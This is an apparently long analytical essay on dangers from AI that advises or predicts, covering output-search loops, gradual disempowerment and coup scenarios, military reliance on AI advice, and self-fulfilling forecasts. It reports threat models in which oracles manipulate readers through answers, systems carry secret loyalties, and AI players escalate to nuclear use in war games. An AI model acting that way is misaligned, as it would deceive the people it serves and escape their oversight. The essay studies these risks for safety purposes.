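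Shah is right that a tool that makes mistakes is a smaller problem than a planner that works around its operators. But his appeal to experience is weaker for the case Wentworth chose. Engineers learned about the levers from pilots' mistakes and could then change every plane. If people learned about the generator's danger from a first garage bomb, its plans would already be everywhere.

Best-of-n selection also complicates the claim that a tool does not optimise against its user. Even if the model does not, a user who picks the most convincing of 1,000 plans is selecting partly for whatever misleads them. The chosen plan can resemble an attempt to deceive, although neither the model nor the user intended one.

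Wentworth's preference for fixes by designers seems sound, and some would take little effort. A scaffold could automatically ask GPT-N about weapons before showing anyone a design, and in his story that one question would have been enough. But someone still has to think of each question in advance. A commenter proposed a more general rule: the system should help only when it believes the user understands the consequences. In the fusion case, it would keep talking with the user until that was clear. The system would then have to judge which consequences matter, which a system that simply answers questions does not do.

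### How the loop compares with a planner inside the model

A loop run by people is slow. AlphaGo Zero's search examined 1,600 possible continuations in 0.4 seconds, while a specialist who spent an hour on each of 1,000 treatment plans would need about 25 working weeks. Having a program run the loop can close much of this gap. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of model outputs, and in many of its mathematical runs each output was itself a small search program. Georgiev and colleagues explain that one slow call to the language model could therefore start a search through millions of candidates that used little compute. For one of the easier problems, the model calls needed to beat the best published result cost a few dollars.

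The loop is easier to observe than comparisons inside a neural network, which leave no similar record. AlphaEvolve's database stores candidate programs with their scores, so an inspector could trace how the winning program came about. Google chose AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula over a neural network trained by trial and error partly because engineers could read and debug the formula. But readable records don't always make the search understandable. Georgiev and colleagues say that the search programs their runs produced were not easy to interpret, even when the resulting mathematical object was clear. And if a loop runs through thousands of candidates overnight, probably nobody reads most of them.

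The advantage in visibility may also be temporary. Novikov and colleagues suggest training the next generation of models on the loop's results. This would produce an amortised policy, which would leave no record of rejected candidates.

The most important difference is that a planner that predicts the results of its actions may treat being switched off as an obstacle, while the search loop stops when the people or code running it stop calling the model. No part of the loop has to represent a shutdown. The plans it selects can still be hard to stop if they are ranked by their predicted final result. Armstrong argues in *Tools versus agents* that plans that keep people coming back to the AI for more advice will then rank higher, even though the AI has no preferences. This should not happen when the ranking ignores how people respond, as when a program scores a molecule or a piece of code.

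The people in charge may also resist stopping the loop. A company that saves 0.7 per cent of its computing power by running it has a reason to continue, and the pressure may be greater where markets or rival states select among the answers.

### When can people check a plan they could not have written?

Some answers are far easier to check than to find. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere without overlapping, beating the previous record of 592. A computer can confirm the arrangement by measuring the distance between every pair of spheres, about 176,000 pairs in all. Similarly, anyone can check the matrix method by multiplying out the 48 products and seeing that they give the right result. In both cases, the checker doesn't need to trust the system or understand how it found the answer.

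Checking gets harder when a claim covers more cases than anyone can try. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to construct certain sets of points in a way that would work for infinitely many prime numbers. In three dimensions, a second AI system derived a formula for the size of one construction, and the mathematicians could compare such formulas with the computed sizes for several primes. A third system then translated a proof into Lean so that a computer could check it. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for that system and there was no exact formula to compare, so the mathematicians had to check the proof by hand, which they could do because they were experts in the field.

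Quantum programs are harder to check, because ordinary computers can test only small or restricted examples. Kohli reports that the agents therefore had to give Lean proofs of their programs' correctness and of the computing resources the programs would need. A proof can replace a test only for a property that someone has stated precisely.

Plans for the world rarely have such properties. A treatment plan may depend on hundreds of claims about biology, and a team that can't judge them all will rely on a summary. Armstrong suggests that the best plan from a superintelligent tool might consist of steps such as funding one laboratory and emailing one politician, which wouldn't show what the plan was for. He argues that the summary is then nearly the whole problem. If the tool chooses summaries by whether people will approve of them, it might describe a plan to kill everyone as a plan to cure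 everyone. Commenters objected that he was assuming an opaque and very powerful system, whereas Karnofsky had in mind a tool whose reasoning people could inspect. Armstrong's worst case requires a tool that searches for approval. A model that doesn't search wouldn't mislead people in this way, but its summaries can still be wrong, and a team that keeps the most appealing ones will select for errors.

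Teams can reduce this problem by scoring the winner again with a measure that was not used to choose it. In the example with normal errors, the plan that scored 4.6 would average only 2.3 on an independent second measure, which shows that the first score was exaggerated. Google's engineers did something like this with the scheduling formula. They tested it on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, and measured the savings again after putting it into use.

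They also limited what a bad formula could do. The formula only ranks machines that Google's existing software has found to be available and able to run the job, so a poor ranking would waste some computing power but could not send a job to a machine that couldn't run it. People can accept a plan they don't fully understand when they have limited its possible effects like this, or when they can try it on a small scale and reverse it.

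The fusion design meets neither condition once the plans are online. Its user could have built a generator to check that it worked, but that test would have covered only what he had asked about. He needed to look for other uses before he published. To find them, he would have had to ask whether the design could help someone build a weapon, or have a reviewer who knew enough about weapons to ask.

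## Can companies and states steer towards disaster with AI that has no goals?

A team that searches through a model's answers chooses what to look for, but companies and states can carry out a similar search without anyone choosing where it leads. They measure something, reward whoever improves the measurement, and grow or shrink according to the results. AI that only advises and predicts can strengthen this search, but the worst outcomes writers describe, in which people can no longer stop the process, mostly require AI that acts.

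### Selection without a planner

Imagine a hospital company that pays its managers a bonus when the average patient stay gets shorter. The managers ask a predictor how various discharge rules would change the average, and adopt the rule predicted to shorten it most. The forecasts are accurate, and no manager wants to send sick people home. But some of the best-scoring rules do that, because a patient who gets worse at home doesn't lengthen the measured stay. The company saves money and buys its slower competitors, and its rules spread to their hospitals.

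Competition can spread a practice even if no organisation changes its mind about it and nobody chooses the overall result. Suppose that organisations that follow AI advice start with 10 per cent of the market and grow 5 per cent a year faster than the rest. The ratio of their market share to everyone else's starts at 1/9 and rises by a factor of 1.05 each year. After 50 years it is 1.05⁵⁰/9, or about 1.27, which gives them 56 per cent of the market.

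They pass the halfway mark after 45 years. With a 10 per cent advantage they would pass it after 23 years, and with a 1 per cent advantage after 221, so a regulation that only shrank the advantage would delay this considerably. Real markets would probably move faster, since rivals can buy the same software.

If the advice made hospitals better, patients would gain from its spread. The danger arises when what makes an organisation grow differs from what people want, and nobody corrects the difference.

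### Getting what you measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes how that gap could widen into a slow catastrophe. The first half of his essay runs roughly as follows.

1. Some goals are easy to measure over short periods and others are not. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell how many crimes it prevented.
2. Machine learning lets institutions try huge numbers of strategies, so they get much better at the measurable goals and only slightly better at the rest.
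3. The measures stop tracking what people care about. Companies increasingly make their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. The police suppress complaints and hide their failures.
4. People notice, improve the measures and add restrictions, which works for a while. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for human reasoning to fix, and the repairs themselves depend on trial and error against some easy measure.
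5. Some states put on the brakes and fall behind economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when everybody agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really do get richer for a time.

An honest predictor is enough for the first three steps. If a police chief asks which policies would reduce reported crime, the predictor might correctly rank a longer complaint form above more patrols. Someone still has to choose the longer form, but a chief whose job depends on the reported crime figures has a reason to choose it.

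However, Christiano had more than predictors in mind. Ben Pace's *What Failure Looks Like: Distilling the Discussion* (2020) includes a correction, based on an exchange between Ngo and Christiano, that the AI systems in this half of the story are not "narrow" or "non-agentic". In Christiano's essay, large reforms fail because "millions of optimizers" oppose them. If the AI only predicts, the opposition has to come from people who benefit from the existing measures, and they can be stubborn but are no cleverer than the reformers.

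### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) focuses on competition. Its main story begins with "management assistant" software that studies a company's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let it direct their staff. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all companies adopt it.

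The most automated companies then trade mainly with each other, in materials, construction, utilities and precision manufacturing. One of them develops software that can improve the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced almost all the workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that consumers have suffered. By the time people agree that the companies are working against them, they depend on the companies too much to stop them, and farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run out.

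Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of being bypassed. Both versions end the same way as the original. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant, where different people lead at different times and the rest keep going if one wanders off. He concludes that aligning or shutting down one company's AI would not be enough, and that governments would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

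The opening of Critch's story needs AI only to give advice, though the software in it can plan. A web of companies that runs without people needs agentic AI. The story also has to explain why a company would end up using its resources against its shareholders, since a company whose AI served them faithfully could be just as automated and efficient as the others. Critch answers that the companies' real objectives are opaque networks of parameters left over from early training, which brings back the familiar problem of misaligned agents.

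AI that has no goals can help companies harm outsiders even when it serves the companies' owners. For example, fishing companies that follow an AI's accurate advice about where the fish are can each outgrow their rivals, while together they catch all the fish. The advice serves every company's owners, at least until the fish are gone.

### What institutions have needed from people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why economies, cultures and states have served people as well as they have. Part of the reason is that people control them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They think the less visible but more important reason is that these institutions could not function without human work and thought. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour and about 70 per cent is consumer spending, so people mostly produce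 things for other people.

In this argument, AI first becomes a cheaper substitute for people, and organisations that resist using it lose ground to those that adopt it. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to make them do so. Institutions already reward some harmful behaviour, and AI pursues those rewards more effectively. Problems in one institution spread to others, for example when companies use their wealth to change the law. Eventually people can no longer influence what happens, and may not be able to secure food or land. This could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions throughout.

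States that live on oil revenue offer a partial precedent. They depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them.

Kulveit and colleagues don't separate AI that advises from AI that acts, so the last column of the table extends their argument.

| What people contribute | Why it keeps institutions responsive | Could advice and prediction replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Workers can strike, and they spend their wages on what they want | Partly, if one person with good advice does several people's jobs |
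| Taxes | Governments gain from educated, productive citizens | Only as far as AI replaces their work |
| Military and police service | Soldiers can refuse orders or let a government fall | In intelligence and targeting, but not on the streets |
| Administration and justice | Officials and judges use discretion | Largely in drafting and assessment, though people still decide |
| Making and sharing culture | Ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out with them | Largely in writing, though people still choose what to spread |

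Replacing people completely requires agentic AI in nearly every row. Partial replacement still matters, because people have less power to refuse when an institution needs fewer of them. A general who needs 2,000 people to choose targets has to worry about what they will tolerate, while one who needs only 20 can select people who will comply.

### Using AI to seize power

A few people could also concentrate power on purpose. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the main obstacle to a coup, which is that its leaders need many others to cooperate. They describe three routes that require different degrees of agency.

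- Leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. The replacements have to carry out orders over many steps, so they must be agentic. Prediction alone could still help a leader find opponents early and manage with fewer loyal people.
- Developers build systems with secret loyalties, such as military robots that pass every test and later take part in a coup. The robots would be agents too. But somebody could also train a predictor to understate threats from one faction. This would take only a learned bias, with no planning, and it would work only if officials relied on the predictor's warnings.
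- A small group gets exclusive access to superhuman help with weapons, strategy, persuasion or hacking. This is the route that depends least on agency, because the group can ask for designs and act on the answers itself. Good strategic advice might still require somebody, or some program, to compare plans by their outcomes.

Without agentic AI, the plotters would still need people to hold buildings and arrest ministers, and those people could refuse. Some risk would remain, since people have staged many coups without AI, but the argument that a coup could soon need almost nobody depends on agentic AI. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several groups access to the most advanced systems. That should work particularly well against the third route, where the advantage comes from being the only people who can query those systems.

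### How far do officials and soldiers rely on AI advice?

Militaries already rely substantially on AI. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe the Maven Smart System, which helps American forces identify targets. Before 2026, army units using it needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had over 2,000 support staff. In the war against Iran, commanders reportedly used it to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), developers are also working on language-model tools to help senior officials with scenario planning and possible courses of action.

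People may adopt AI without deferring to its advice. To test whether they defer, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022. Each participant judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw a recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly made some recommendations wrong.

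On the easier aircraft, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. If we count only trials with wrong advice and adjust for differences between the groups, the rates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45 per cent of trials. That mistake can also kill people, as it did in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes overrode a combat system that had correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, and shot the airliner down.

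These results offer some reassurance that people don't simply obey machines. But the participants had not seen the system be right over a long period, and Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate. An officer whose software has been right for six months may check it less than a cadet taking a 12-minute survey.

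An organisation's procedures could also tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, as Kahn and colleagues point out. The dispute over Lavender, a system that Israel used to generate targets in Gaza, illustrates the difference between an officer's carelessness and an organisation's rule. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) repeats largely unverified testimony that officers sometimes spent as little as 20 seconds checking a target. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of such hasty checks were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the crucial choice was a rule about acceptable error, and more careful officers would not have changed it.

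Evidence from civilian settings is thinner and points in different directions. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made forecasts about a municipal task and revised them after seeing advice. When two AI systems made recommendations, people gave their own first judgement only about a third of the weight. Someone who had guessed 90 and saw two recommendations of 120 would end up near 110. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that participants rated AI advisers as more rational and trustworthy than human ones, but gave about the same amount to charity whether they had an AI adviser, a human adviser or none.

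Another worry is that AI advice makes decisions more alike. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that talking to an AI model pulled choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations across 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. This could improve decisions if the people at the extremes were mistaken. But competition between institutions corrects errors only when some of them act differently, and many institutions that consult the same model might make the same mistake at once.

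#### What the models recommend in war games

War games with AI players show what a model might suggest, but not whether a leader would accept it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action that could differ from it.

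Both sides made nuclear threats or gestures in 95 per cent of the games. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in between 64 per cent (GPT-5.2) and 86 per cent (Claude) of their games. GPT-5.2 used them in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the menu, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Full strategic nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, once.

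The models in Payne's games played leaders rather than advisers and reasoned about their opponents before each move, so the results are evidence about systems that plan. A network without search might give similarly aggressive advice if it had learned from such reasoning, but the games don't show whether it would. League and Dawson (2026), who ran their own game between two nuclear-armed AI players, say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation.

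The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) offers a comparison closer to real advice, between an AI council and a human council in a simulated Taiwan Strait crisis. The AI council made recommendations on nearly every aspect of the crisis, including evacuation plans and public messaging, while the human council concentrated on a few urgent decisions. Leaders who received the AI's list would still have to decide what mattered. To measure how advice affects those decisions, Rautenbach recommends running many simplified games with human players, some with AI support and some without. He says much of what people currently believe about this effect rests on theory and historical analogy.

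### Do institutions correct themselves?

Societies often correct harmful behaviour by companies and states, though sometimes late. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes, as an example of economic power corrupting other institutions. Many countries did eventually restrict smoking.

Christiano gave a reason to expect less correction in future on the AXRP podcast (2021). Once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, he said, they have no other way to get it done, and the workers could stop them from changing course. This argument is strong if the AI consists of workers but much weaker if it only answers questions, because an adviser cannot resist when people stop asking. A company that gave up the advice in the market example would return to slower growth, which it could survive. States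 at war might find it harder to give up the advice, since a small delay in choosing targets could make them lose the war.

Voters and owners are another safeguard, because they can replace a government or a board. Kulveit and colleagues reply that using one institution to control another may only move the problem from one to the other. If the state taxes AI companies and supports citizens who have lost their jobs, it gains power over those citizens and no longer needs their taxes. This seems right for an economy that runs on AI labour. Where AI only advises, the state still needs most people's work, so they keep much of their bargaining power. Their votes are still a weaker safeguard if they rely on crime figures and hospital statistics that institutions have learned to improve artificially.

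Sceptics can also say that none of this is new, since companies have always lobbied and officials have always tried to make their figures look good. Christiano accepts that the early stages would look much like ordinary lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues answer that even the worst regimes of the past depended on people, which limited how far they could go. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, notes that the scenarios all assume that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people steadily lose power. That assumption needs defending, since mass unemployment or political unrest might well interrupt it.

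The problems with AI that has no goals are mostly familiar, as sceptics argue, but some of them are already dangerous enough to cause disaster. Rival states came close to nuclear war several times in the twentieth century without AI. Advisory systems could raise the risk of nuclear war by leaving leaders less time to think, or lower it by catching false alarms. Which effect is larger depends partly on rules that governments can set now, such as how long a commander must wait before acting on a recommendation and who has to check it.

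## Can a prediction bring about the disaster it predicts?

It can, if people believe the prediction and respond in a way that makes the event more likely. Suppose a government asks an AI system whether a rival state will attack, and the system puts the chance at 60 per cent. The government's generals move forces to the border, the rival's generals do the same, and war becomes more likely. This can happen even if the system had no goal and compared no plans.

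In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank judges that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts, as when drivers avoid a road because a traffic jam is forecast and the jam never forms.

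A prediction can bring about some disasters, but not most natural ones. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* gives four conditions for a prediction to fulfil itself: people find it credible, they use it, the outcome is sensitive to how they use it, and it comes true as a result. A prediction of an asteroid strike fails the third condition. Predictions of bank runs, shortages and wars can meet all four, because these events consist largely of people reacting to what they expect others to do.

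### A forecast that can be right in two ways

Suppose a trusted AI system publishes the probability that a bank will fail this year. If the figure is below 30 per cent, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If it is 30 per cent or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank has a 98 per cent chance of failing.

A fixed point is a prediction that is accurate once people have reacted to it. This bank has two, at 0.10 and 0.98. A forecast of 0.50 is not a fixed point, because publishing it would cause a run and make the true probability 0.98. Requiring accuracy therefore doesn't determine which of the two forecasts to publish, although the bank usually survives if the forecast is 0.10 and almost never survives if it is 0.98.

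A common way to score forecasts is squared error. We count a failure as 1 and survival as 0, subtract the forecast, and square the difference. An accurate forecast of p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the forecast of 0.10 and about 0.02 for the forecast of 0.98. The forecast of 0.98 scores better because the result of the run is nearly certain.

Suppose a company tests two predictors on 1,000 such banks each and keeps the one with the lower error after its predictions are published. One always predicts a 0.10 probability of failure, and about 100 of its banks fail. The other always predicts 0.98, and about 980 fail. The company keeps the second because its error is much lower. Neither predictor compared any outcomes. The company chose between them, possibly without ever looking at how many banks failed.

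A predictor trained only on past data cannot improve its score by changing the world, because its developers compare its outputs with events that have already happened. But it may still reach the bad fixed point. If similar banks failed 35 per cent of the time during a bad decade, the predictor will output 0.35, and publishing that figure will start a run. Developers who retrain it on the results will get a model that outputs 0.98, which is now correct, and further retraining will not change that output. If the past failure rate had been 25 per cent, the same procedure would have settled at 0.10.

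Training on past data thus removes the push towards disaster, but the outcome then depends on the starting point. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* relies partly on consequence-invariance, which has the same limit on its own, because a training process that never rewards real-world effects doesn't reward good ones either.

### Stable and optimal predictions

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two properties that a developer might want in a model. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that arise once people are using it, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error of all models when each is judged on the data that its own use would produce. In the bank example, both fixed points are stable, but only 0.98 is optimal. Optimality here depends only on the predictor's error and doesn't take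 the depositors' losses into account.

When a forecast affects the outcome, the forecast with the lowest expected error need not be accurate. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time when the forecast is 50 per cent, and each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the chance of heads. A forecast of 75 per cent is then accurate, and its expected squared error is 0.188. A forecast of 83 per cent makes the coin land heads only 77 per cent of the time, yet its expected squared error is lower, at 0.183. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the expected error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

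When the world shifts in response to a model, developers usually retrain it on the new data, and then do so again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process settles on a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where:

- ε is the sensitivity of the world, meaning the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters;
- β is the smoothness of the loss (the measure of error), or how quickly its slope can change as the parameters or the data change;
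- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, or how sharply it curves upwards around its lowest point.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that number is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance by a factor of about 1,000. If the world responds too strongly to predictions, or the loss lacks either of the other properties, retraining may never settle. For example, a traffic model might predict a jam, so every driver stays away. The retrained model then predicts an empty road, every driver comes, and the forecasts keep alternating.

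The bank example violates the condition, because moving the forecast from 29 to 30 per cent raises the chance of failure by 88 percentage points. Retraining still settles on a fixed point, but the first forecast determines which one. Panics usually involve this kind of sudden shift, so the guarantee is least likely to hold in a panic, which is when people would most want it.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from optimal, and develops methods that directly minimise error after deployment. This makes sense for a lender whose losses come mainly from wrong predictions. The same objective would favour the run if it were applied to the bank.

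### Medical models that look accurate while patients die

Hospitals use models to predict how patients will fare, and doctors change their treatment in response. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a model can harm patients and still appear to work well. In the paper's example, a medical centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, so it treats only those predicted to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

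The table adds invented numbers to this example, with half the patients in each group. Its last row gives the AUC, a standard measure of how well a model separates patients. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half.

| | Everyone treated | Treatment follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
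| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
| Six-month survival, all patients | 60% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

One patient in ten dies who would otherwise have lived, but the model's AUC improves, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would consider the model a success.

Helpful models can look worse for the same reason. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is about to suffer a dangerous fall in blood pressure. If doctors respond with fluids and drugs that prevent the fall, the warning is recorded as a false alarm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result about calibration. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often events happen, so that, for example, events given a 20 per cent chance happen 20 per cent of the time.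 In the setting they study, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed treatment in any way that affected outcomes.

Retraining can make the harm permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that reserves ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10 per cent chance of survival. A model predicts a 9 per cent chance for certain transplant patients. They die without ECMO, so the retrained model predicts a zero per cent chance for similar patients. Even if ECMO improves enough to save such patients, the hospital will never collect the data that would show this.

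These papers don't measure the harm in real hospitals. Balcarcel and colleagues use hypothetical cases, and van Amsterdam and colleagues rely on proofs and simulated data, in which some harmful models raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without any extreme treatment effect. The harm can therefore arise under ordinary conditions, but how often it does is unknown. Hospital records are a poor way to find out, because a patient who died after doctors stopped treatment might have died anyway. Both groups recommend trials that randomly assign care teams to work with or without the model. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests an easier partial remedy: giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced.

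### Predictors that might choose their answers for their effects

The hospital model outputs one number per patient and does not represent what doctors will do with it. Writers on AI safety worry more about predictors that can model their readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, argue that most oracles will be motivated to gain control over the world by manipulating people through their answers. Their oracle is an agent that still searches over outcomes. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* attributes the motive to how the oracle is scored, because an oracle judged on predictive accuracy does better if its answers make the world more predictable. For instance, a widely trusted oracle could move share prices by forecasting them.

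Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes the worst case by writing that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one". This would give a predictor an incentive to cause deaths, but it would still need an answer capable of getting people killed. *Predicting perverse donors* suggests that although a predictor cannot act directly, its predictions might lead people to do things they would never have thought of. That would depend on whether such strange predictions confirm themselves better than mundane ones, and whether the AI can explore enough possibilities to find them. A system that does not search would not find them unless something else did the exploring.

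Hudson lists four ways in which a predictor could come to exploit its own influence:

1. It searches over possible predictions when it runs and picks the one with the best expected score.
2. Some selection pressure besides ordinary training favours it, such as economic competition.
3. It learns from historical data, and then generalises badly to a setting where it knows that it can influence the result.
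4. Developers build powerful models by some process other than gradient-based training.

Ruling out runtime search closes the first route but not the second. In the bank example, the company was choosing between predictors that did not compare outcomes. Abram Demski's 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* describes a similar problem. The builders of a prediction machine find it reassuring that it only minimises prediction error, but if many small predictors inside it compete for influence, those that make self-fulfilling forecasts will tend to win.

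Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) are more hopeful in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They think prediction is a simple enough objective for training to instil it more reliably than most goals. They imagine a myopic predictor, which makes the best prediction it can with each output and never chooses an early output to make later predictions easier. Such a system would not turn the world into a supercomputer to forecast better. But myopia doesn't settle the bank case, where the forecast changes the event it predicts.

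They also warn that a model trained to predict text may predict what other AI systems would write, and propose prompting it to predict what humans would write instead. For the same reason, stopping a predictor from modelling itself might not prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. If it has information about another system whose forecasts always seem to come true, it could predict that system's forecast, and its own readers would then make the forecast come true.

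### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's best-known remedy is the counterfactual oracle. For each question, a random device decides whether anyone will see the answer. Suppose it hides one answer in ten. Nobody reads that answer, and an automatic system later scores it against what happened. Users see the other nine, which are never scored. A comment under *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* explains that this removes the incentive to manipulate, because manipulation can increase the reward only if somebody vulnerable to it reads an answer that earns a reward, and no answer is both read and rewarded.

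Wei Dai's post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the scheme in machine learning terms. Paul Christiano had already proposed the same idea, which he called "counterfactual oversight", for training a system to imitate a human overseer.

The discussion of Dai's post raised the problem that training might produce a system with the wrong aim. The developers want a system that minimises its error in the current episode only, assuming that the device has hidden the answer. That is a rather unnatural aim, and many others would earn the same score. A system that also aimed to reduce error in future episodes would have a reason to use its visible answers to influence those episodes. This objection applies mainly to systems that pursue an objective when they run. A network that merely reproduces good forecasts has no such aim,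 although a sufficiently capable one might work out that self-fulfilling forecasts exist without meeting one in training.

Another difficulty arises when several groups run their own oracles. Suppose ten oracles forecast the same market and each independently hides a tenth of its answers. When one oracle's answer is hidden, the chance that the other nine are hidden too is one in a billion, so each oracle would learn almost entirely from outcomes that the others had influenced. Using the same random draw for all ten would fix this, but rival firms would have to agree to it.

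Even a perfect counterfactual oracle forecasts what will happen if nobody reads the forecast, which is not what its users want to know. Suppose depositors are already nervous and the bank would fail with probability 0.40 if no forecast appeared. The oracle would report 0.40, but once its users published that figure, the probability of failure would rise to 0.98. The scheme removes the reward for causing a run, but users still have to consider how publishing the forecast will affect the outcome.

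The paper's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, may choose only from a short list of answers. This makes it hard for the oracle to send a manipulative message, but it doesn't protect the bank if both 10 and 98 per cent are on the list.

### Can a better scoring rule keep a predictor honest?

A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters who can't influence an event always expect their best score from reporting exactly what they believe. Squared error and the logarithmic score used to train language models are both strictly proper. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that this guarantee no longer holds when forecasts influence events. For every strictly proper rule, some situations have exactly one fixed point, yet another forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world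 responds, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of 0 or 100 per cent.

The coin example shows why. Slightly exaggerating an honest forecast reduces accuracy very little, because the loss grows with the square of the exaggeration. The effect on the coin grows in direct proportion to the exaggeration, so for small exaggerations the benefit is larger than the loss. Oesterheld and colleagues also give a bank example in which the chance of a run changes smoothly with the forecast and the fixed points are 10, 60 and 90 per cent. By our calculation, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 100 per cent, although the true chance of a run would then be about 95 per cent, so a predictor that maximised its score would overstate the danger and cause most of it.

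For events with only two outcomes, they show that a suitable scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as the designer wants, provided the designer knows a limit on the forecast's influence. Such rules are impractical because they must penalize some mistakes far more than others. Suppose each percentage point in the forecast can shift the event's probability by up to half a point, and the designer wants the error to stay within 0.01. Under their rule, accuracy near two-thirds would have to count about 360 times as much as accuracy near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated worlds with five outcomes each, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

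Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, tries adding audits that penalise a forecast more the further it is from the honest one. In the coin example, a penalty equal to the square of the gap would lower the best forecast from 83 to 78 per cent, but no finite penalty would lower it to 75. Honesty becomes optimal in Chan's model if every forecast earns the same flat fee, so that only the audit matters. But an auditor who knew the honest probability would hardly need the forecast, and Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

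A simpler idea is to add a bonus to the score whenever the bank survives. The rule remains proper, and in the first bank example any bonus above 0.08 makes the 10 per cent forecast score better than the 98 per cent forecast. But the bonus rewards the predictor for the outcome as well as for accuracy, and the designers must decide in advance which outcomes are good. Most people who propose predictors as a safe kind of AI are trying to avoid both.

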